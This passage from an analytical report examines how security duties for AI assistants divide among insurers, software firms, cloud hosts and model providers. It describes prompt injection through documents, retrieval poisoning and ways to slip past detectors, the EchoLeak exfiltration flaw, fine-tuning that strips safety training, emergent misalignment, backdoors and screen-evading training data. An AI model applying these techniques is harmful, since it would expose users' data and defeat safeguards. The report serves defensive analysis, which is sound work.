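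The text of the published PDF has "Provider-managed" in all 20 provider cells, including those for layers that the customer is supposed to own. Somebody probably filled in the rows with one value and never corrected them. The error also affects layers outside IaaS. The two incompatible labels appear together in seven of the 20 pairs of cells. In another 11, the customer's cell reads "Shared", which is supposed to mean that both parties have obligations, while the provider's cell implies that the provider does everything.

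A firm that rents bare machines to run its own model might read the platform row and conclude that the cloud host patches the operating system, when the host would leave that to the firm. CoSAI also directs companies with existing Azure documentation to this section when they convert their assignments to the framework's five layers, so they could copy the mistake into their own records.

The appendix has a sensible division for IaaS, and companies should use it instead:

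| Layer | Customer's part | Provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Primary ownership | Platform compliance and separation of tenants |
| Information | Ownership | Data sovereignty and isolation |
| Application | Ownership | Access management for the infrastructure |
| Platform | Operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring | Computing, storage and networking |
| Model provider | Obtaining, licensing and deploying the model, and its safety | Depends on where the model came from |

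Here both parties have work in the same layer but own different things. In the platform layer, for example, the provider secures the storage and the customer secures the software that serves the model. The matrix used one label per cell, but a whole layer is too large for one label to show this division.

### When a duty needs two parties

Chuvala (2026) puts the rule more bluntly in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, saying that "shared" is not a valid final answer. Chuvala, a security consultant who sells help with such mappings, gives the example of a company that runs its application on Cloudflare's platform and calls Anthropic's model directly. If the company asks who is accountable for "the platform", it gets two names. Chuvala treats this as a sign that the activity is too broad, and says the company should instead ask who keeps the application's platform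 running, which is Cloudflare, and who keeps the model available, which is Anthropic.

The rule works well when the components are separate. It also allows two companies to screen the same bills, which is useful, although CoSAI's wording about preventing overlaps seems to discourage it. If the host's filter and the software firm's filter count as two components, each can have its own accountable party and both can keep running.

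Joint duties are harder. For the fraud scores in the claims database, CoSAI's case would make the insurer accountable for classification and the software firm for access control. If the insurer enters the classification in its own register and the firm never receives it, both have done what their entries require, but policyholders can still read their fraud scores.

The companies could fix this by treating the handover as a third activity with its own accountable party. For example, the software firm might be accountable for obtaining the current list of confidential columns before each release. But several activities may cross each interface between the five parties, so a complete list of handovers would be long. It is probably enough to assign an accountable party to the handovers whose failure would expose data or move money.

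Some results cannot be divided among the parties in this way. Suppose the model provider promises that its model will obey at most 10 percent of planted instructions, and the software firm promises that its filter will miss at most 20 percent. The insurer wants to know what share will succeed against the finished assistant. If both failure rates are at their promised limits, the share is 2 percent if the failures are independent (0.10 × 0.20), 10 percent if the filter misses every instruction the model obeys, and zero if the filter misses only instructions the model ignores. Both promises hold in all three cases, so the insurer needs someone to answer for the combined rate. The software firm is the obvious choice because it selects the model and the filter and can test them together.

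Incident response can also be shared. Carnegie Endowment's *Dividing Responsibility Among Stakeholders Macro Cases Printout* (2022) found that some cloud companies share incident management with their SaaS customers for both the software and the operating system. The host can collect logs and the software firm can decide whether to suspend the assistant, but someone still has to coordinate them while money is leaving the account.

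Opinions differ on how much a single owner should be accountable for. *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, from the consultancy Crowe, argues that no single AI risk owner exists because there is no single AI risk. In contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything an agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. CoSAI's rule falls between the two, allowing many owners but only one for each component. CoSAI does not apply this rule consistently, because it lets the orchestration provider and the application developer share accountability for the most autonomous agents.

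These positions can be combined. The insurer can hold one company responsible for the assistant as a whole and still keep a list of who is responsible for each component. That company then has a reason to look for gaps between components, which the list doesn't cover.

Naming one accountable party can still obscure what the others must do. Even if the software firm is accountable for the combined rate, it can't retrain the model, and an update by the model provider could double the rate overnight. In CoSAI's row for application safety systems, the model provider's entry is "Support", which might mean anything from giving a month's notice of every update with fresh test results to providing an email address. CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix*, an online explorer for an earlier draft on Stout's website, makes the entry even vaguer by displaying both "responsible" and "supports" as "shared".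 The software firm could keep CoSAI's single accountable party and replace "Support" with a specific task, such as "gives 30 days' notice before changing the model".

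## Who counts as the model provider when a model is hosted, open or fine-tuned

The published divisions of responsibility all give duties to a model provider, and mostly assume that this is the company that trained the model. That assumption works best when one company trains, runs and maintains the model. But the software firm behind the claims assistant gets its model through a cloud host. It could also download a free model and run it, or fine-tune either kind. Each choice changes who does the model provider's work, and can leave some of it assigned to no one.

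### Models sold through another company's cloud

Anthropic's Claude models make a useful comparison because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell them. AWS runs the models on Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider, which the provider cannot access. AWS therefore looks after the copy of Claude that answers the software firm's requests, although Anthropic trained the weights.

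In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic runs the models itself. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions, one on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the buyer pays through Azure for both. The Fable models, Anthropic's most capable general release, are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft describes Anthropic as the data processor and as the party that provides the service-level agreement, the promise about how reliably the service will run. A software firm that uses Claude through Foundry therefore relies on Anthropic for much of what a cloud host normally does, even if it thinks of Microsoft as its host.

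One cloud can also sell the same model under two arrangements. Google Cloud has a version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. AWS offers Claude through Bedrock, where AWS alone processes the data, and through "Claude Platform on AWS", which Anthropic provides and where both companies process the data.

For Claude, the work divides roughly like this:

| Question | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
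|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | AWS | Google or Anthropic, depending on the version | Anthropic |
| Who checks prompts for misuse? | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who sets the retirement date? | AWS | Google or Anthropic, depending on the version | Anthropic |

The answers depend on the model as well as the cloud. Microsoft itself runs many of the other models in its catalog and does not pass prompts to their makers, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older Foundry portal. If the software firm switched from one of those models to Claude, its bill would still come through Azure, but Anthropic would process policyholders' messages.

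#### Who can read the prompts

The answer to this question changed several times in 2026. In June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models "on every platform where these models are offered" (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). Bedrock at first complied by sending the data to Anthropic, the change that Securosis criticised. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that AWS withdrew the models after three days at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive.

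AWS has since taken over the checking. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a company must agree to let AWS keep its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and possibly have people read them, before using Fable 5 or 5.1. AWS does not share them with Anthropic, even under the still-available setting that once permitted it. Most other models on Bedrock don't require human review, and choosing the more permissive setting does not make AWS keep data from those models.

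Google Cloud keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for the models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's. Both Google and the model provider run automated tools over the logs, and Google's staff may read what those tools flag. For Fable 5, the buyer must also agree to share the data with Anthropic. Someone must accept these terms once for each project and confirm that they have authority to bind their company, which is a better safeguard than the single command that opted in a whole Bedrock account in June.

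Anthropic is now trying to separate monitoring from holding the data. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores retained data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. On 23 November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. AWS still describes the Bedrock version as planned, and eligible companies using Bedrock have no data retention until the end of December.

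This is probably good for policyholders, since fewer companies would hold their bills. But the software firm now has to protect a month of claims messages in its own storage, which are worth stealing. A division of duties the firm wrote in June would have been wrong about this by September and might need changing again in January.

#### What the monitoring is for

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS checks for breaches of its own terms and those of the model providers. Anthropic says it wants to catch misuse including fraud, cyberattacks and the use of stolen customer credentials. If a thief used the software firm's key to plan attacks, this monitoring might reveal it. It is much less likely to catch the plumber's doctored bill, which asks for a permitted payment. AWS also checks "offline", after the model has answered, so the money might already be gone.

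The software firm therefore still has to watch for attacks on its own assistant. It should also check that its tools can detect changes to the retention setting. InfoQ found that Bedrock recorded these changes under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a detector that monitored only the usual source would miss them.

Reporting is less settled than monitoring. AWS emails the account holder about suspected violations and may suspend access if nobody replies, which could shut down the claims assistant. These emails concern the software firm's behaviour, but the firm also needs to hear about problems with the model.

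Suppose Anthropic discovers that one version of Claude is unusually likely to obey text hidden in invoices. On Bedrock, AWS knows which companies use that version and Anthropic understands the flaw, but neither knows which of those companies let the model pay claims. CoSAI makes the platform provider responsible for notices about platform incidents and the model provider responsible for publishing vulnerabilities. Anthropic would therefore be responsible for publishing the flaw, but someone at the software firm would have to look for it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but that doesn't guarantee that the software firm or the insurer will hear promptly either.

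#### Who retires old versions

Anthropic stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the platforms it operates, including Foundry, on 30 November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. AWS is keeping the model on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, but users should expect a higher price from January, set by the model provider. Claude 3 Haiku's retirement date was 20 April on Anthropic's own service, 23 August on Google Cloud (according to its *Partner model deprecations*), and 10 September in many Bedrock regions.

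These dates matter for security because each test of the assistant covers only one particular model. When the software firm moves to a new version, it has to measure again how often planted instructions succeed. Neither Anthropic nor AWS moves users to a replacement automatically, so if the firm misses the date, its requests fail and the insurer may have no working claims channel.

The notice period also varies. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, but tells cloud platform users not to rely on its emails. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, lists notice periods of six months for most models and 45 days for others. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, follows OpenAI's schedule instead, with exceptions for safety or compliance.

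Once AWS has marked a model for retirement, an existing user may lose access after 15 days without using it. A software firm that keeps last year's model only for emergencies could therefore find it unavailable when needed.

### Open-weight models without a supporting provider

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Suppose the software firm downloads one and runs it on rented machines. The publisher trained the model and distributed it, so it fits the usual definitions of a model provider. But many publishers release their models "as is", without a warranty, under licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The publisher may fix a flaw, warn people about it or do nothing, and the firm has no contract to rely on.

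Published shared responsibility models mostly assign the publisher's work to whoever runs the model. CoSAI makes a company that deploys an open model on rented infrastructure fully accountable for the model's behaviour and for the governance of its training data. The company can test the model's behaviour, but it usually can't meet the training data requirement as written because it can't inspect the data, which the publisher may never have released. Elsewhere, CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for checking training data, which is more realistic but doesn't bind a publisher that hasn't promised to do so.

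A chief information security officer at Oracle writes in the company's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* that a cloud host is generally not responsible for security flaws in a model its customer chose to run. The customer must protect the model's weights and make sure nobody has tampered with them. Microsoft makes anyone who downloads a model from its catalog responsible for how it handles data, and warns that it does not scan every model in the catalog for vulnerabilities that could leak data.

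Some duties pass to the software firm, which can perform them if it has the staff. Others lose their owner:

| Duty | With a hosted closed model | With an open model the firm runs |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Host or model provider | The firm |
| Watching for misuse | Host, model provider or both | The firm |
| Retiring an unsafe version | Whoever runs the service | The firm, with no outside deadline |
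| Warning of new flaws | Model provider | Nobody has to, so the firm must search for warnings |
| Retraining the model to remove a flaw | Model provider | Nobody has to, though the firm could fine-tune or replace it |
| Vetting the original training data | Model provider | Perhaps the publisher, and the firm usually cannot check |

Firms can easily overlook that a downloaded model has no retirement date. The provider of a closed model eventually shuts it down, which forces everyone to move to a newer one. A downloaded model can run for as long as the machines do, even if people have known for two years how to manipulate it. The software firm would have to set its own retirement date and perhaps decide in advance what kind of flaw would bring that date forward.

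Open weights also have security advantages. The model provider cannot read policyholders' bills, change the model suddenly or retire it during the busiest month for floods. Researchers can examine the weights, and the firm can confirm which version it is running. A capable firm might reasonably prefer these advantages to a large provider's promise of support.

When a firm rents an open model from a cloud host, the host takes on some of the responsibilities that would otherwise have no owner. It runs the machines and controls access to its copy of the weights, but may still make only limited promises about the model itself. AWS will remove several Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, after which customers could run the same weights elsewhere. Monitoring also differs for open models. AWS keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, but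 exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

In the claims assistant, it makes sense for the software firm to answer to the insurer for an open model that it selected, because the firm could have chosen another and the insurer may not know which model it uses. But the firm can't vet 15 trillion tokens of somebody else's training data. The record should show that nobody has performed that duty, so that the insurer can decide whether to accept the risk. Writing "application builder" in the cell would hide the fact that the duty hasn't been performed.

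### Who provides a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is harder to classify because two companies have now trained the model. The three schemes that deal with it most directly give different answers:

| Scheme | Position of the company that fine-tunes |
|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | A model provider, if it "develops, trains, and distributes" the fine-tuned model |
| CoSAI | Responsible for the fine-tuning, while the model provider is accountable |
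| Amazon's Scope 4 | Owner of the fine-tuning work, which creates "a new, enhanced model" |

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's definition, a company that fine-tunes a model and sells it to other builders is clearly a model provider. The software firm's position is less certain. It has fine-tuned a model, but it puts that model inside its own assistant and never distributes the weights, so on a strict reading it is only an application provider.

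CoSAI's table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. But CoSAI defines a model provider as anyone who develops, trains, evaluates or tunes models, including companies that significantly modify one for distribution. If the software firm doing the fine-tuning counts as a provider under that definition, it has both roles; otherwise, the original provider is accountable for training that the firm designed. CoSAI also lists fine-tuning decisions and managing training data among the customer's duties on a managed platform, which fits poorly with making someone else accountable for the result.

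Amazon's version makes it clearest that fine-tuning gives the company a new model. But the original provider is still involved, and AWS tells companies in Scope 4 to check both the host's terms for the service and the model provider's terms for the model.

#### Answering for data the provider has not seen

The original provider often cannot inspect the fine-tuning data. For example, on the serverless service in Microsoft's older portal, the tuned model is for the buyer's use only, and Microsoft does not use the training data to improve anyone's models unless the buyer asks. This protects the old claims letters, but it also means the original provider may never learn that a fraudster forged some of them.

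The original provider should not be held responsible for the forged letters under Porter and colleagues' test, which is whether a party could have foreseen and avoided the harm. However, it could foresee that some fine-tuning would damage the model's safety training. It can measure how easily that happens, publish the results and give builders tests to repeat. If it runs the tuning service, it can also screen the fine-tuning data.

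A small software firm that fine-tunes a model may know far less about safety training than the company that did it. The firm might test whether the model still writes polite claims letters and never check whether fine-tuning has made it easier to manipulate. This is a good reason to make the original provider supply the tests, and perhaps help interpret them. The firm should still be accountable for running them, because only it has the finished model and can refuse to deploy it.

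The software firm also depends on AWS's schedule for retiring base models. Once AWS has announced the end of a base model, nobody can start a new fine-tuning job on it, although existing tuned models can run until the final date. If a policyholder then asked the firm to erase her letter, the firm could not repeat the fine-tuning without the letter on the same base model in Bedrock. It would have to withdraw the tuned model or quickly build a replacement on a newer base model. The firm or the insurer would still be responsible for erasing her data, even though AWS sets the schedule.

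### How fine-tuning can undo safety training

In an early study, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service and then gave it requests that it should refuse (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Before fine-tuning, 1.8 percent of its answers were clearly harmful. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the figure to 88.8 percent.

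Qi and colleagues also trained the model on public collections of everyday instructions and answers, with no intention of making it less safe. The rate of harmful answers rose from under 6 percent to over 30 percent. This result is more worrying for an honest software firm because it shows that a builder can damage safety training by accident. The models tested are old, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

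In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do with great power, while the original model gave none. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

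That comparison is a problem for anyone who vets data one item at a time, because the model apparently learned from the context as well as from the code. An insurer's old letters could have a similar effect if, for example, many of them gave policyholders wrong reasons for refusing a claim. Nobody has shown that they would, but a reviewer who looked only for forged invoices would not think to test for it.

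Open models are also vulnerable to deliberate changes. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained open models on a single harmful prompt, which raised the success rate of harmful requests to gpt-oss-20b from 13 to 93 percent on one benchmark. A publisher's safety tests are therefore weak evidence about a copy that somebody else has modified, and a software firm that downloads such a copy should repeat the tests.

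#### Screening the data

A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data for harmful material. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, tests how reliable such screening is. The researchers asked Claude to produce training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could try repeatedly and learn from the results, and it eventually succeeded. Most of the successful data consisted of stories and role-play.

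The test was demanding because the attacker could practise against the provider's screen, which a fraudster slipping a few letters into an insurer's archive normally couldn't do. The target was also a small model, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for commercial services. It does show why the provider's screening of the data is not enough evidence that a tuned model is safe, and why someone has to test the model after tuning.

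In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues report that, in small models, poisoned examples that did little by themselves could produce a backdoor when combined with clean examples that contrasted with them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Testing the data in separate batches could therefore miss the problem.

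This matters when two companies divide the work. Suppose the insurer supplies old claims letters and the software firm adds clean examples of its own. Each company could train a trial model on its own data and truthfully report that it found nothing wrong, yet a model trained on both sets could still have a backdoor. The software firm should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture, although a backdoor may not show up unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

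Fine-tuning can also repair some of this damage. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). However, someone has to notice the problem before they can fix it this way.

Most of these experiments measured whether a model would answer harmful requests or express harmful views, not whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a plumber's bill. Safety training and resistance to prompt injection may fail together or separately, so the software firm needs to test both in the original and tuned models. If 2 percent of planted instructions succeeded before fine-tuning and 9 percent succeed afterwards, the firm caused the increase, regardless of who is called the model provider.

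### The European Union's one-third threshold

A company that modifies a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, can take on a provider's legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. As an indicative threshold, the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* treat the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

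A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens processed and then by six. Training an original model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, arithmetic operations. A modifier would have to use more than a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes this model on 10,000 claims letters of 500 tokens each, repeated three times, for a total of 15 million tokens. For comparison, the last row of the table shows ten harmful examples of the same length, repeated five times in training.

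| Training | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| 10,000 claims letters, three times | 15 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% |
| Ten harmful examples, five times | 25,000 | About 10¹⁶ | 0.00000017% |

Fine-tuning on the claims letters uses about one 333,000th of the threshold, so the firm would need more than three billion letters to reach it. Yet in 2023 a dataset like the one in the last row was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Compute measures the amount of training, but even a small amount can change a model's most important behaviour.

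The firm may not know how much compute was used to train a closed model. In that case, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models, or a third of 10²³ otherwise. Even the lower threshold is more than 5,000 times the compute required for the claims letters.

The threshold is reasonable because, without one, thousands of small companies could have to complete a model provider's paperwork just for fine-tuning a model to follow their house style. Compute is also easier to estimate than a change in the model's behaviour. A modifier that meets the threshold has obligations only for its modification, so it need not document training that another company carried out. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at the time and presented it as a rule for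 the future.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The obligations have applied to providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. A software firm below the threshold does not have these obligations, but it may have others as the supplier of an AI system, under data protection law or under its contract with the insurer.

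The one-third rule would therefore be a poor way to assign security duties. The software firm might argue that it isn't the model provider, the original provider might reply that it never saw the letters, and both could be correct. A shared responsibility model could use a much lower trigger and require any company that changes a model's weights to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. For the claims assistant, that would mean running the same few hundred doctored bills through both versions before the new one is allowed to pay claims.

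## Who owns the documents a model retrieves

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, but it has its own security problems. The claims assistant usually searches copies of the insurer's files. The software firm makes these copies, and the cloud host stores them. A copy can lose the original's access rules, and it can contain text that an outsider wrote.

### From the insurer's files to the prompt

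Suppose the insurer keeps its policy documents and claims files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-storage product, and lets both clerks and policyholders use the assistant. Retrieval then takes five steps, and the first three happen before anyone asks a question.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A program reads the files and copies their text | The insurer decides which folders the program may open, and the software firm decides which ones it copies |
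| Splitting | Software cuts each document into passages of perhaps 100 words | The software firm, with the orchestration provider's tools |
| Indexing | A model turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a search service stores the numbers with the text | The cloud host runs the service, and the software firm decides what else to store with each passage |
| Searching | The service returns the passages closest in meaning to the question | The software firm writes the search, and the cloud host runs it |
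| Inserting | Software adds those passages to the prompt | The software firm, with the orchestration provider's tools |

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines the score that ranks the passages as *S*(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*T*)). The function *f*_Q turns the question *Q* into numbers, *f*_T does the same for a passage *T*, and Sim measures how close the two results are. The service returns the *k* passages with the highest scores.

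The retrieval score doesn't account for who is asking or who wrote the passage, so a search that relies on the score alone can show a clerk a document she has no right to read, or give the model text that an attacker wrote.

### How an index loses permissions

The insurer's fraud team keeps notes on suspicious claims in a SharePoint folder that only its members can open. The copying program has its own account, which can open every folder, so the notes end up in the index. A clerk from another team asks why a claim is taking so long, and the assistant quotes the fraud team's suspicions about the policyholder. The folder's permissions haven't changed, but SharePoint didn't check them because the assistant took the notes from the index.

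Search indexes and retrieval software have no built-in support for SharePoint's permissions, according to Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026). The article describes a program built for a customer with highly sensitive documents. The program identified who could open each document, including through permissions inherited from a folder, and stored that list of users and groups with the text. The search then returned only passages whose list included the person asking.

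A developer might give the copying program access to every site in the company when it needs only two. Email addresses can change, so the engineers identified people by permanent ID numbers. The stored list also goes out of date. If the insurer closes a folder to a clerk at nine in the morning and the program next runs at midnight, she can still find its contents for 15 hours. Microsoft suggests updating the index more often for sensitive material, or whenever a permission changes. The insurer should choose the acceptable delay because it knows what is in the folder, but the software firm sets the schedule.

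### Where the check belongs

A model cannot enforce access rights on text in its prompt, so the check has to come earlier. The search itself should exclude passages the user is not allowed to see. Microsoft advises against searching everything and removing those passages afterwards, because by then the text has already reached the application.

This requires work from three companies. The insurer has to set the right permissions on its files. The software firm has to copy those permissions and tell the search service who is asking. The cloud host's service has to apply the filter correctly.

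Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes a service that carries out the host's responsibilities. The application sends a token identifying the user, and the service looks up the user's groups and builds the permission filter. If the service can't check the permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list.

Two earlier preview versions returned every document, including protected ones, when an application used its own key and sent no user token. A software firm that forgot the token would have had an assistant that seemed to work perfectly, since no results were missing. In November 2025, Microsoft changed the service to withhold protected documents when the token is missing. The same mistake now produces too few results, which somebody will probably report. The firm is still responsible for sending the token, but forgetting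 it does much less damage.

The service supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file but only 32 for a file in Azure Data Lake, another storage product, and it may not enforce entries beyond the limit. A firm that moved the insurer's files into Data Lake before indexing them could therefore lose some of the files' permissions.

Policyholders are harder to handle than clerks because they probably have no account in the insurer's staff directory. Microsoft describes a simpler filter for such cases, where the application sends an identity as text and the service looks for documents with matching text. The service can't verify the identity, so if the software firm's program sends the neighbour's customer number, the host's filter will work as designed and return the neighbour's claims. The firm should therefore be accountable for the whole check, since only its program can establish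 who has logged in.

### Poisoned documents

A passage that the user is entitled to read can still be dangerous. It might contain a prompt injection or a false statement, such as that the policy covers damage it excludes. The plumber's doctored bill endangered one claim, but if the insurer files the bill and the software firm indexes the claims files, the hidden text can reach the model again whenever a search selects that passage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that material planted before retrieval can persist across questions and sessions.

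Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker can change a system's answers by planting a few texts in the collection it searches. Each text has to score highly enough for the search to return it, and then lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. When the researchers added five such texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions.

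That test favoured the attacker. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill all five places. Korn planted one document per question, and the basic system retrieved ten passages. The planted document claimed that many outdated sources were wrong and that the latest data supported the false answer. Korn tested it on 921 factual questions in four systems that all used GPT-5-mini.

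The simplest system puts the retrieved passages in a prompt and asks for an answer. The attack succeeded on 81.9 percent of the questions that this system had previously answered correctly. It succeeded on 24.4 percent in the most resistant system, which let the model write programs to search and compare a much larger body of text. Both systems answered about 92 percent of questions correctly without the attack. A third design, in which ten copies of the model debated the passages, failed to answer 41.4 percent of questions even when nobody had planted anything, though this may be partly due to Korn's version of the design.

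The questions were about facts in Wikipedia, and the attacker did not adapt the document to each system, so the percentages would be different for insurance claims. But all the systems used the same model. Holding the model provider accountable for the model's weaknesses therefore leaves out a large part of the risk, which depends on how the software firm builds the assistant.

#### Filters and how researchers test them

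The software firm could also filter the passages before the model reads them. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested seven defences against 13 attacks. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, cite its finding that detectors that examine the content had "negligible impact" on optimised attacks.

Kumar and Sahaym suggest that other studies report nearly perfect detection because the planted texts they test contain obvious clues. The published code for PoisonedRAG starts every planted text with an exact copy of the target question, so a filter can catch these texts by matching the question, without detecting anything false. Of the 21 published evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least eight used texts with this clue, and five others used texts with a different one, such as unusual length.

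The researchers then deleted only the question from the original attack's texts. The search still returned 93 percent of the texts for their target questions, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19 to 76 percent. An attacker who knows that the question helps filters detect these texts can delete it just as easily.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report the deployed filter's false-positive rate, which is how often it blocked genuine documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the filter described above blocked 9.8 percent of them. If it checked ten genuine passages per question, it would remove about one, which might be the clause that excludes slow leaks. A software firm buying a filter should ask for its miss rate and false-positive rate at the same setting, and ask how the vendor made the test documents.

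#### What each party can do

The insurer controls who can add or change a document, and it knows which version of a policy is current. That knowledge matters because Korn's attack worked largely by calling correct sources outdated. This planted claim is more believable if the collection really does contain three old versions of the policy, so removing superseded documents is part of securing the application.

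Whoever operates the index can record where each passage came from, log which passages each search returned, and delete a poisoned document's passages. In the claims assistant, the cloud host provides these functions, but the software firm has to use them. If the insurer deletes a doctored bill from SharePoint and the firm leaves its passages in the index, the assistant will keep retrieving them.

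The software firm also decides what each source may influence. It could have the assistant use only insurer-approved policy documents to decide whether a claim is covered, and use bills only to find the amount. A false statement about coverage in a plumber's bill could not then affect the coverage decision, although the bill could still misstate the price.

### EchoLeak

The best-known flaw of this kind was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract internal data by sending an employee one email. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an unrelated question, instructions in it could make Copilot's answer send private information to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* lists the chat history and any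 files Copilot had fetched among the data at risk.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public information in *EchoLeak*. The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on which web addresses the program could contact. Microsoft had built all three, and customers could not repair any of them. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but told customers they did not need to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

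Aim Labs says that Copilot's default configuration had very likely put organisations at risk before the fix, but that customers could restrict Copilot with data loss prevention (DLP) tags, which mark sensitive content, or set it to ignore external email. They would have had to do so without knowing about this particular flaw, but the general danger was public. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which all combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

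Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant use internal sources by default and external ones only when the user asks. They argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used a stranger's email to answer a question about an internal project. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound for that attack.

Microsoft now offers a version of this protection, but customers must turn it on. *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announced a control that keeps email from outside the organisation out of Copilot's answers. A public preview began in June 2026. In November, Microsoft postponed the general release from January 2027 to June 2027, two years after the disclosure of EchoLeak.

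The control has drawbacks. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested it and found that Copilot could no longer find an external message that was still in the inbox. The block also covers messages that arrived before the company switched it on, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question. It treats mail from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as external. The article suggests limiting the block to likely targets, such as executives.

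Most of an insurer's email about a claim comes from policyholders, plumbers and garages, so blocking all external email would make Copilot nearly useless to a claims clerk. That is a fair reason to let customers decide, but a weaker reason to leave the control off by default, because Microsoft could exclude external email from answers unless a clerk asks about a particular message.

### What the published divisions say

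In CoSAI's table of prompts, the row for retrieved documents has the customer under IaaS, "Shared" under PaaS and the application developer under SaaS.

The IaaS answer is reasonable, because a company that runs everything on rented machines also builds its own index. Under PaaS, the software firm and the cloud host share the duty, but the row doesn't specify each one's part. The Azure documentation suggests a sensible split, in which the host applies the filter and the firm supplies the permissions and the user's identity. The SaaS answer fits EchoLeak, since Microsoft built the product and only Microsoft could repair it.

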